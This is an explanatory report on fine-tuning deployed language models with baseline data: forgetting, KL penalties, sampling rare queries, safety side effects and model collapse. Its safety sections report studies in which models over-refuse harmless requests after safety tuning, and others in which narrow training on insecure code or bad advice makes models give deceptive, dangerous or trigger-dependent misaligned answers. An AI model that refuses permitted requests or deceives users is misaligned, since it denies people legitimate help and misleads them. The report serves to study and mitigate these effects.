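Llama's pretraining data isn't public, so the experiments used two replacements. One was pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3. The other was text that Llama generated before the update when prompted with only the marker that opens every document. Although Llama had been made into a chat model after pretraining, this text still resembled its pretraining data. The samples included the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

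With a KL penalty, Llama's own text and the OLMo text both almost eliminated forgetting. With the ordinary loss, the OLMo text increased forgetting. Marek and colleagues suggest this was because the model had to learn a second new distribution on top of Verilog. The ordinary loss did better on Llama's own text, but still not as well as the KL penalty, a gap they attribute to noise from small batches.

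They also compared self-generated text with the original pretraining data, which they had for a 205-million-parameter model. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model forgot least with a KL penalty, whether they applied it to the original data or to the model's own samples. It forgot only slightly more with the ordinary loss.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a more favourable result for public text. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues trained four Qwen 2.5 chat models on five small writing tasks, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. Without baseline data, the models' scores fell by an average of 15.4 points across six general benchmarks. Adding one passage of public web text per training example, with the ordinary loss function, reduced the drop to 5.4 points. Three passages reduced it to 4.6, and seven did no better.

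The two experiments differ in model, task, length of training and choice of web text, so it isn't clear why the same method helped in one and hurt in the other. A team that uses public text can avoid this uncertainty with a KL penalty. The penalty requires running π0 on every baseline example, which takes extra time and normally enough memory for a second copy of the model. LoRA doesn't need the second copy, because switching off the added weights recovers π0.

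Substitute text can also be a misleading measure of what a model has kept. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron and Qwen models on legal and German text, using Nemotron's pretraining data as the baseline for both. Their method replays the text on which a model's predictions have worsened most. For Qwen, it clearly reduced the rise in loss on general text, but its advantage over ordinary replay was smaller on tests of skills. They suggest that loss on another model's data is a weaker guide to what Qwen can do.

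### Answers to instructions

Text that a chat model generates without a prompt may not preserve how the model talks to users. Shi and colleagues compared several kinds of baseline data while teaching three chat models new facts from technical and biomedical documents. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and subject. "Gain" and "forgetting" mean the same as in their sweep of baseline shares.

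| Baseline data | Loss | Gain | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| Answers about the new facts | KL | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Model's own text, without a prompt | KL | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| A public dataset's answers to general instructions | Ordinary | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Model's own answers to the same instructions | Ordinary | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| Model's own answers to the same instructions | KL | 15.5 | 2.4 |

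Replacing the dataset's answers with the model's own, while keeping the same prompts and loss, cut forgetting by more than half. Switching from the ordinary loss to a KL penalty then made little difference. The noise in the ordinary loss therefore seems to matter less than the prompts and who wrote the answers.

Unprompted text did worse here than in the Verilog experiment partly because the tests were different. With unprompted text, the models still lost 14 points on instruction following but less than one on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which scores barely changed even without baseline data. Marek and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests, so they would have missed most of the damage to written answers.

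The comparison somewhat favours instruction prompts because they covered instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation, which are close to the skills in the benchmarks. Shi and colleagues didn't test safety behaviour or long documents. The penalty on answers about the new facts also covered only about a tenth as much text as the other KL penalties, so its poor result may reflect the small amount of text as well as the content.

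Teams can combine sources of baseline data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public. Jupiter-N's developers mixed some of that data with ordinary synthetic examples and long reasoning traces, both generated by the unmodified Nemotron model.

### Why the model's own wording helps

An earlier method applied the same idea to the new training targets. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B Chat rewrite each reference answer in its own words. For mathematics, they kept the rewrite only if its final answer matched the reference, and otherwise used the original. They then fine-tuned the model on the results.

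Ordinary fine-tuning on a tool-use dataset reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 29.4% to 21.5%. Fine-tuning on rewritten answers instead left accuracy at 29.1% and improved tool use slightly more. As Yang and colleagues replaced a larger share of the original answers with rewrites, forgetting decreased steadily and the model's answers stayed closer to those it gave before training.

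Later tests were less favourable. In *SelfAug*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to answer questions from retrieved documents. They compared rewriting with two alternatives: adding instructions and answers that the model had generated, and penalising changes in the model's predictions on the text of the training queries. The penalty needs no extra data. All these runs used LoRA, and scores on the new task can range from −100 to 100.

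| Method | New task | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −13.1 | 71.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.8 | 48.8 |
| Rewritten targets | 4.3 | 54.7 |
| Self-generated instructions | 6.2 | 58.0 |
| KL penalty on query text | 10.9 | 62.1 |

Rewriting protected instruction following the least and reduced performance on the new task the most. Huang and colleagues note that it also has trouble with answers that need a fixed format, such as JSON. The queries in this experiment included long retrieved documents, so the KL penalty covered a lot of varied text. The penalty might help less with short refined queries.

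Rewriting is most relevant when a person or another model wrote the refined outputs, because π0 can put them into its own words. But π0 already has the right answer when it rewrites, so it can leave out the exploratory reasoning it would need without help, as happened in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Baseline data that π0 writes before training avoids this risk.

In *Talking to Yourself*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write both sides of question-and-answer dialogues, then mixed 10,000 of these with 10,000 examples from five language tasks. Across five models, five general benchmarks and two ways of training, this gave the best result in 40 of 50 comparisons with other fine-tuning methods, including mixing in public dialogues and freezing the lower layers. It didn't always preserve the original score. When training updated all of Llama 2 13B's weights, its instruction-following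 score fell from 46.0% to 24.8%, compared with 2.2% without the dialogues.

Sun and colleagues then varied which model wrote the dialogues, while always training Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Author of the dialogues | GSM8K | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.8 | 61.1 |
| No dialogues | 65.6 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3 8B itself | 74.2 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.8 | 60.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.4 | 58.0 |
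| Llama 2 7B | 50.3 | 54.3 |

Dialogues from any of these models helped with instruction following. For mathematics, using dialogues from Qwen or Llama 2 was worse than using none, even though Qwen is better at mathematics than the model being trained. A close relative of the deployed model may therefore be an adequate substitute for it, but a stronger model from another family may not be.

Mathematics practice in the dialogues seems to explain little of this result. Only about 5% of Llama 3 8B's dialogues involved mathematics, logic or code, and removing them lowered its GSM8K score only from 74.2% to 73.7%. Sun and colleagues conclude that much of the forgetting comes from adapting to an unfamiliar style, and that familiar text counteracts this.

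The experiment supports that conclusion better than their mathematical argument does. They argue that mixing in the model's own samples shrinks the stylistic part of each update while preserving the part that teaches the task. But at the start of training, the average gradient on those samples is close to zero, so diluting the batch with them shrinks both parts equally. The samples can protect the model only by pulling it back once it has begun to drift.

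### Spare capacity, learning rate and LoRA

Even good baseline data can't prevent forgetting if a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. They pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing any of its English ability, but one pretrained on 17,000 could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

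Small models trained on very large datasets are therefore most at risk. But a set of refined outputs contains much less to learn than a new language. Suppose the set has 7,000 answers of 600 tokens each, or 4.2 million tokens. Even if a model with 8 billion parameters had to store 2 bits per token, it would use only about 0.05% of its capacity. Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain severe forgetting in a typical update.

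Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but replay mattered more than size. Riemer and colleagues, however, found that larger models forgot more when fine-tuned without baseline data, with drops ranging from 9.3 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 20.9 in the 14-billion one. They chose their learning rate using the 3-billion model, which may have put the larger ones at a disadvantage.

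A low learning rate reduces forgetting but slows training. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, halving a rate that was already low doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same result, without reducing forgetting further. Adding baseline data let them train at a high rate without much forgetting, so the extra examples can save time overall. Their evidence on capacity and learning rate comes from very small models, and only the Verilog experiment used one with a billion parameters.

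LoRA is a poor substitute for baseline data, even though it leaves the original weights in place. In Marek and colleagues' mathematics experiment, it learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. The 15.4-point average loss in Riemer and colleagues' study also came from LoRA, where the added weights made up less than 0.5% of each model. LoRA did halve forgetting in Shi and colleagues' study, but it also cut the gain on new facts from 15.2 points to 5.1. Huang and colleagues found that LoRA forgot more as they increased the number of trainable weights.

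### Errors that the baseline data preserves

Self-generated baseline data preserves the deployed model's faults along with its skills. If π0 answers 8% of ordinary queries wrongly, a random sample of 3,000 answers contains about 240 wrong ones, and the model is trained to reproduce them as if they were correct. Sun and colleagues warn that mixing in such data may even amplify inaccuracies, unsafe content and biases.

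Some of these errors contradict the refined outputs. Suppose a shop's assistant gives an outdated returns period, and the team corrects 200 answers that customers complained about. The baseline sample may contain another 60 answers that give the old period but drew no complaints. Removing the corrected queries from the baseline data won't remove these. The team has to search the baseline answers for the fault itself, which it can do only for faults it knows about.

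Dropping a faulty baseline example is usually safer than correcting it. Once the example is dropped, the model no longer trains on the wrong answer, and the refined outputs can change that answer. A corrected example would be another refined output, written in the refiner's style. However, checking every answer and keeping only the correct ones removes the most difficult queries from the baseline data, which leaves the model's behaviour on them unprotected.

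The original training data may contain right answers where π0 gives wrong ones, so a team might use that data for subjects π0 often gets wrong and π0's own answers for subjects it usually gets right.

### Covering rare queries

Self-generated baseline data also covers only the prompts the team samples. Logs of real traffic are a natural source, but a random sample of them can miss rare queries. In a sample of 3,000, a type of query that makes up 0.1% of traffic appears three times on average. One that makes up 0.02% has a 55% chance of not appearing.

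To cover rare queries, a team can sort its traffic into groups and set the number of prompts for each. This example divides 3,000 prompts among five invented groups:

| Group | Share of traffic | In proportion | Minimum of 100 | By square root | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 70% | 2,100 | 2,000 | 1,450 | 600 |
| Writing | 20% | 600 | 571 | 770 | 600 |
| Code | 8% | 240 | 229 | 490 | 600 |
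| Tax | 1.9% | 57 | 100 | 240 | 600 |
| Medicine doses | 0.1% | 3 | 100 | 50 | 600 |

A minimum of 100 examples per group gives questions about doses 33 times as many examples as proportional sampling would, and reduces the number of everyday questions by only 5%. Square-root sampling, which sets each group's size in proportion to the square root of its traffic share, helps moderately rare groups more than the minimum does. Equal shares, which Shi and colleagues used for their five categories, make sense when each group matters equally, but here they would leave everyday questions with less than a third of their proportional number.

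Giving rare groups extra examples shouldn't distort their answers, because the best-fitting answer to an untouched query doesn't depend on how often the query appears. Groups that contain many corrected queries are an exception.

Sorting the traffic is harder. Grouping queries by embedding similarity finds common subjects but can merge a rare subject into a larger, similar one. The team can also group queries by language, length, customer type and number of conversation turns, and list rare queries where a mistake would be serious. Only 25 of Shi and colleagues' 9,600 prompts included earlier replies from an assistant, so their results provide little evidence about long conversations. The logs should also cover enough time to include seasonal queries, such as those about tax returns.

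The team should then generate new answers to the prompts with π0, because logged answers may come from an earlier version of the model or have been sampled at a lower temperature. A length limit can cut off many answers. In Shi and colleagues' data, more than a third reached the limit of 512 tokens. Truncated answers are still useful as long as the training software doesn't add an end-of-text marker, which would train the model to stop there.

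Rare groups aren't necessarily most at risk. When Thede and colleagues trained Nemotron on German text, some categories of knowledge degraded much more than others, and replay in fixed proportions largely preserved these differences. If one category would have lost a point more than another without replay, it still lost 0.93 points more with a 17% replay share, and 0.78 with a 32% share. Their adaptive method, which replayed vulnerable categories more often, reduced the difference to 0.39 with an average share of 24%.

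The method scores each baseline text by how much the model's loss on it has risen since training began. If y is an answer that π0 gave to query x, and it contains |y| tokens, the score is

[log π0(y | x) − log πθ(y | x)] / |y|

A score near zero means the model still predicts the answer as well as before. The average score over many sampled answers measures how far the model has drifted from π0, adjusted for length. Thede and colleagues recalculate the scores throughout training and compare them with how much the model still has to learn from each new example. This comparison requires training a separate specialist model first.

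A team with limited resources can use a simpler version by running a short trial update, averaging the scores within each group, and taking more baseline prompts from the groups with the highest averages. Jin and Ren's forecasts of which answers will break serve a similar purpose but require a forecasting model. The group averages need several dozen answers each to be reliable, which is another reason to set a minimum for rare queries.

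## Can safety corrections make a model refuse too much, and can other corrections make it less safe?

Training a model on many corrections of unsafe answers can make it refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Training it on corrections about other subjects can unintentionally weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Baseline data limits both problems, but only if its prompts cover the behaviour at risk.

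### Constitutional AI's supervised stage

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known method for mixing refined outputs with ordinary samples. The researchers started with a model they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it prompts designed to produce harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. They then asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it. The revised answer called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

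The researchers repeated this step four times for each prompt, each time using one of 16 written principles chosen at random, and trained the new model on all four revisions. To keep it helpful, they also trained it on ordinary answers that the same helpful model gave to harmless prompts.

| Training data | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answers to harmful prompts | 182,831 | 4 | 731,324 | 73% |
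| Ordinary answers to helpful prompts | 135,296 | 2 | 270,592 | 27% |

The baseline share λ is 0.27, counted by examples. But Bai and colleagues trained a pretrained model on this mixture, not the helpful model that had written the answers. The pretrained model had no assistant behaviour to lose, so it had to learn helpfulness from the ordinary samples. The 27% is therefore weak evidence of how much baseline data an update to a deployed model needs.

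The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Over the four revisions, harmlessness scores from a model of human preferences kept rising while helpfulness scores fell. The scores were for answers to harmful prompts, where being less helpful is often the aim, so the fall in helpfulness doesn't show that the model became less helpful on ordinary requests.

Crowdworkers then compared the trained models in open-ended conversations. The new model was less harmful than the helpful model that had written its training data, but also less helpful. A third model, trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback on both qualities, beat the new model on both. Some of the lost helpfulness may come from imitating samples instead of using reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues don't report results for a model trained only on the ordinary samples, which would have separated this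 effect from that of the corrections.

The later stage of training in "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" used reinforcement learning, with an AI model judging which answers were less harmful. Too much of this training made the trained model overly harsh towards harmful prompts, or led it to add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles that guided the judge to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

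### A replication on a smaller model

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the process with Llama 3-8B. After teaching the model to follow instructions, Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 revised answers. In a second stage, Zhang used 5,000 pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one in each pair that GPT-4o had picked as less harmful.

The success rate of harmful requests fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations marked out of 10, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the loss was in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28. The first-turn score fell from 6.84 to 6.63.

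The final model sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day. Zhang traced this to revisions that contained repeated emojis, which the model had apparently generalised to repeated sentences. A simple filter could have removed them before training. Zhang suggests that larger models resist this kind of overfitting, but didn't test one.

The replication can't show whether a lack of ordinary samples contributed to the lower MT-Bench score. The paper doesn't mention mixing any in with the revisions, but the replication also used a much smaller model, far less data and a different second stage, and Zhang reports scores only after both stages.

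### Harmless requests that the model starts to refuse

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as "How can I kill weeds?". If π0 would have answered it properly, the refusal is a negative flip on an untouched query. A training set of only refusals, like other sets of only corrected failures, has no examples of where the correction should stop, so the model may refuse anything that looks similar to a harmful request.

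In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained the original LLaMA 7B to follow instructions, adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones. Adding 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the mixture, made the model's answers much less harmful. With 2,000, or 9%, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts. This change did not show up on general benchmarks. For example, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

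Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran the experiment closest to fine-tuning on refined outputs, reported in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They gave two Llama 3 chat models 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as a role-play or a hypothetical. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt and kept the prompts that produced both safe and harmful answers. They then trained each model on one of its own safe answers per prompt, starting with the prompts that had most often produced harmful answers.

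Some runs alternated these examples with an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, also paired with the model's own answers. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model, which trained on 1,194 jailbreak prompts, half of those eligible. The control run used the same number of ordinary harmless prompts instead.

| Training data | Jailbreaks that succeed | Refusals, harmless but jailbreak-like | Refusals, plain harmless |
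|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks, half harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Random jailbreaks, half harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

When the harmless examples were left out of training, the 3-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose to at least 90%. The model had written every training answer itself, so familiar wording doesn't prevent over-refusal.

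Mixing in harmless prompts at λ = 0.5 removed much of the damage, but not all. If 1% of a product's requests were jailbreak attempts and the rest were plain harmless requests, the mixed update with the hardest jailbreaks would prevent about six harmful answers per 10,000 requests and cause about 970 extra refusals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the harmful answers are. Gupta and colleagues tried no other ratio, so a larger share of harmless prompts might have done better.

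In their mixed runs, training on the hardest jailbreaks protected best against jailbreaks, but training on random ones caused fewer refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. A team that corrects only its model's worst failures may therefore need to mix in more harmless examples.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests on one subject can also make it refuse harmless requests on others. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on its own refusals of harmful political requests. The model's rate of unsafe answers on broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts from XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, rose from 2% to 74%.

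### Harmless examples and explained refusals

Adding safety corrections without adding other examples can easily cause over-refusal accidentally. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, did this with a Brazilian Portuguese model of 1.7 billion parameters. They increased the refusal examples to 1,539 but kept the general examples at 200, which cut the general share of the mixture from about 49% to 11%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Restoring the general share to 49% reduced over-refusal to 24%. The model still refused some questions, such as how to help a friend in crisis, and adding more examples of such questions reduced over-refusal to 12%.

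Menezes and colleagues then kept the refusal and helpful examples fixed and varied only the general data. With 10% general data, the model refused 11 of 34 harmless test prompts, compared with two at 50% and four at 60%. It refused all 16 harmful test prompts when the general share was 30% or less, and failed to refuse one or two at higher shares. They recommend 40%, where the model refused three harmless prompts and failed to refuse one harmful one. But with one run per setting and so few prompts, the rise in over-refusal at 60% could easily be noise. On larger tests, a version with 48% general data refused 97% of harmful prompts and 9% of harmless ones.

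General data works less well when it looks nothing like the requests that the model wrongly refuses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a method that extracts harmless phrases from the harmful training prompts and writes new, harmless requests around them. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" are normal in questions about databases. In one experiment with Llama 2, adding general instructions from the Alpaca dataset sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while using the new requests instead kept these refusals much lower. The new requests also improved safety.

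The wording of the safe answer also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared answers that only state a refusal, answers that only explain what is wrong with the request, and answers that do both. Models trained on explanations alone refused the fewest harmless requests, at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples. The revisions in *Constitutional AI* similarly engaged with the request and explained the objection. That paper reports that an earlier assistant, trained on human feedback that favoured evasive answers, could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

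### Corrections that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on Alpaca, and the model's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The rate for Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

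Adding safety examples to GPT-3.5's training data recovered only part of the loss. The rate was 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Qi and colleagues had expected this because OpenAI aligned the original model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may be more effective than fine-tuning on safety examples.

Alpaca's answers are in another model's style, so refined outputs close to π0's own wording might do less damage, but Gupta and colleagues' control runs suggest that some risk remains. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on its own answers to plain harmless prompts, its rate of harmful answers to openly harmful requests rose from 1.1% to 6.8%. The smaller model's rate rose from 8.0% to 10.6%, although fewer jailbreaks succeeded against it. Baseline samples that include only everyday requests may therefore fail to preserve refusals, even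 if π0 wrote every answer.

The remedy is to include harmful requests and π0's refusals of them in the baseline data. *GR-SAP* (2026) proposes using the model's own answers this way when the original safety data isn't public.

More safety data isn't always better. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while training three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on school mathematics. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests. With one safety dataset, a few examples made attacks succeed much less often, but adding more sometimes made them succeed more often again. The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to the few kinds of risk that the examples covered.

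### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

Training a model on faulty answers can make it behave badly on other subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave deceptive answers and dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. A refiner that regularly introduced security flaws while fixing other faults could accidentally create similar training data.

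Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether mixing in harmless data prevents this. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, mixed with different amounts of harmless instruction data. The harmless answers came either from a public dataset or from the original model, which answered the same kind of prompts. The table shows the results on general questions, averaged over the four harmful datasets.

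| Harmless data added, relative to harmful data | λ | Misaligned, public answers | Incoherent, public answers | Misaligned, own answers | Incoherent, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.8% | 18.1% | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 10.1% | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.2% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 2.2% | 18.5% | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| 20% | 0.17 | 1.2% | 29.6% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.4% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 13.3% |

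Adding a small share of this data removed most of the broad misbehaviour. At higher shares, public answers made more of the model's replies incoherent, but the model's own answers did not. The 32-billion-parameter version needed a larger share. Adding 5% public data reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 30.3% to 5.2%, and adding 50% reduced it to 1.0%. Each setting had only one run.

Kaczér and colleagues also tested a KL penalty on the new training examples themselves. It kept misaligned answers below 2% and almost eliminated incoherent ones, but it prevented the model from learning arithmetic in which the symbols had new meanings. A penalty on refined outputs would likewise make the corrections harder to learn, so a team should apply it to baseline prompts instead.

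Adding harmless data also didn't remove the narrow fault. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice still gave harmful answers to about half of the medical test questions, whatever the mixture. We would expect this from the theory of the baseline share, in which data about other queries doesn't change the best-fitting answer to a given query.

The broad misbehaviour may not be gone either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when the mixture was 90% insecure code. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to format the answer as a Python string, misaligned answers rose to 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code in the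 mixture. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up 5% of the mixture.

The cue for misaligned answers can be a subject as well as a format. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on harmless data afterwards worked better than mixing, but some misalignment remained. After 10,000 helpful examples, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python format, about ten times its rate without that format. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that light fine-tuning reversed this kind of misalignment. A team that tests only ordinary conversation could overestimate how well either remedy worked, so its tests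 should also imitate the format and subjects of the refined data.

### Correct answers that cause harm elsewhere

Removing every faulty answer from the training set still leaves a risk, because advice that is right in one situation can be wrong in another that looks similar. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four Llama and Qwen chat models on 1,000 appropriate answers about keeping and sharing information, such as research data or open-source code. They then asked them about situations where privacy mattered, such as what to do with the data of an app's users. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% before training to 12–31% after.

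The same effect appeared with other topics. After training on answers about selecting farm animals by sex, the models gave misaligned answers to 29–51% of questions about gender equality. Results on general safety tests changed little, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

Adding general safety data didn't reliably help with privacy, even when it made up 80% of the mixture (4,000 safety examples to 1,000 training examples). But adding 50 appropriate answers to privacy questions, less than 5% of the mixture, brought misaligned answers back to their original rate.

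The explanation resembles the kernel account of how corrections spread. The original models represented the training and privacy questions similarly, and fine-tuning shifted both sets of representations in similar directions. When Bakman and colleagues made them less alike during training, misalignment fell in most cases.

These experiments exaggerate the danger for an ordinary update, because a language model wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples. But the effect also appeared with 391 examples selected from Dolly, an existing instruction dataset. In one example, the task was to choose which vehicles to avoid if you didn't want a flat tyre. Models trained on such choices were more likely to choose which groups of job applicants to avoid than models trained on random Dolly examples.

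To write the 50 examples, a team has to know which situations are vulnerable. It could start with the most common types of correction and list cases where the same advice would be wrong. For instance, if many refined outputs tell users to keep old files, the baseline data should include questions about customers' personal data that the company should delete.

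## Do the effects build up when the cycle is repeated?

A side effect that is small after one update may fade, stay small or grow over the next ten. In experiments, training a model on copies of its own outputs rarely makes a trait grow. A trait is much more likely to grow when every cycle selects for it and nothing ties the new model to data or weights from before the first cycle.

### Model collapse

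Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in a series of models trained on one another's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied series in which each model was trained only on text its predecessor generated. Rare content disappeared, and the text eventually stopped resembling the original data.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the cause with a die. Ten rolls of a fair die miss the number 2 about 16% of the time. If someone then reweights the die to match those rolls, it can never land on 2 again. A number that came up too rarely, but at least once, can still recover by luck in a later round. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time a series of models takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the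 word occurred in the original data. A word with three occurrences therefore disappears about a hundred times sooner than one with 300.

Keeping the old data can prevent the effects from building up. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. They used each model to generate a new dataset of the same size, then trained the next model from scratch. When they replaced the old text with the new, loss on real test stories rose with every generation. When they added the new text to the original stories and all the earlier generated text, loss stayed level or fell. Models trained on an equally large set of purely generated text still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger training set alone doesn't explain the difference.

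The same paper gives a mathematical reason, using linear models. Suppose the random noise in one generation's data adds a squared error of v to the model. With replacement, each model keeps the previous model's error and adds its own, so the squared error after n generations is nv. With accumulation, the i-th dataset is only 1/i of the training data when it is added. This dilutes its noise by that factor, so it adds a squared error of v/i². The total, v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), never exceeds 1.65v. Accumulation was less effective for a model that generated faces, where error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

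A fixed set of real data can also stabilise the series. Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2023 that a series starting near the best achievable model stays near it if generated data makes up less than a third of each training set. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to larger shares of generated data, as long as the best achievable model is close enough to the real distribution. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found in an experiment that models kept their performance over one to three rounds with 10% to 20% generated data.

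These series mostly start each model afresh, while a product team usually continues from a capable model. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, without corrections or retained data. They trained OLMo 2 models for three rounds, each on a billion tokens generated by the current model. Average scores on six benchmarks fell by 0.9 to 1.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.7 to 2.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. Choosing text by its perplexity didn't produce an improvement. One round on a billion tokens of real text raised the smaller model's average, so the training settings alone don't explain its decline.

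Three rounds of uncorrected self-training did modest damage to a capable model. A refinement cycle uses far less text, and it adds outside information whenever a person, a search tool or a test suite supplies the correction. If the deployed model corrects itself unaided, the cycle is closer to Nakamura and colleagues' experiment.

### The best weight for fresh data

A team that collects new real data in every cycle can calculate how much weight to give that data. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, studied a series of models, each trained on a fresh batch of real data and a batch generated by the previous model. When the two batches are the same size, the best weight for the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

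The simplest case is estimating an average. Let v be the squared error of an average taken from one batch of real data, and V the model's long-run squared error. If real data get weight w, then

V = w²v + (1 − w)²(V + v)

The last term contains V + v because the generated batch carries the previous model's error plus its own sampling noise. Solving for V gives

V = v · [w² + (1 − w)²] / [1 − (1 − w)²]

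Using only the latest real batch (w = 1) gives an error of v. Weighting the real and generated data equally reduces it to 0.67v, and the best weight reduces it to 0.62v. The generated data help because the previous model retains information from earlier real batches that the team no longer has. As w approaches zero, the error grows without limit, which is model collapse.

This result doesn't mean λ should be 0.62 in a refinement cycle, because the calculation assumes that the real data are an unbiased sample of what the model should produce. Baseline answers contain the deployed model's faults, and refined outputs contain the refiner's preferences. Those preferences push the model in the same direction each time, so random error is only part of the problem.

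### When every cycle selects for the same trait

Ferbach and colleagues studied this kind of push. Users of image generators often see four pictures and keep one, and the pictures they keep can end up in later training data. In Ferbach and colleagues' model, a user chooses among K samples with probabilities proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is a score for how much people like sample x. If K is large and the next model fits the chosen samples exactly,

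p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p_t)

If an output scores log 2 higher than the others, its odds against them double in every cycle. If the model is trained on no other data, it ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs available at the start. Repeating this for t cycles has the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, so the effective penalty weakens with each cycle.

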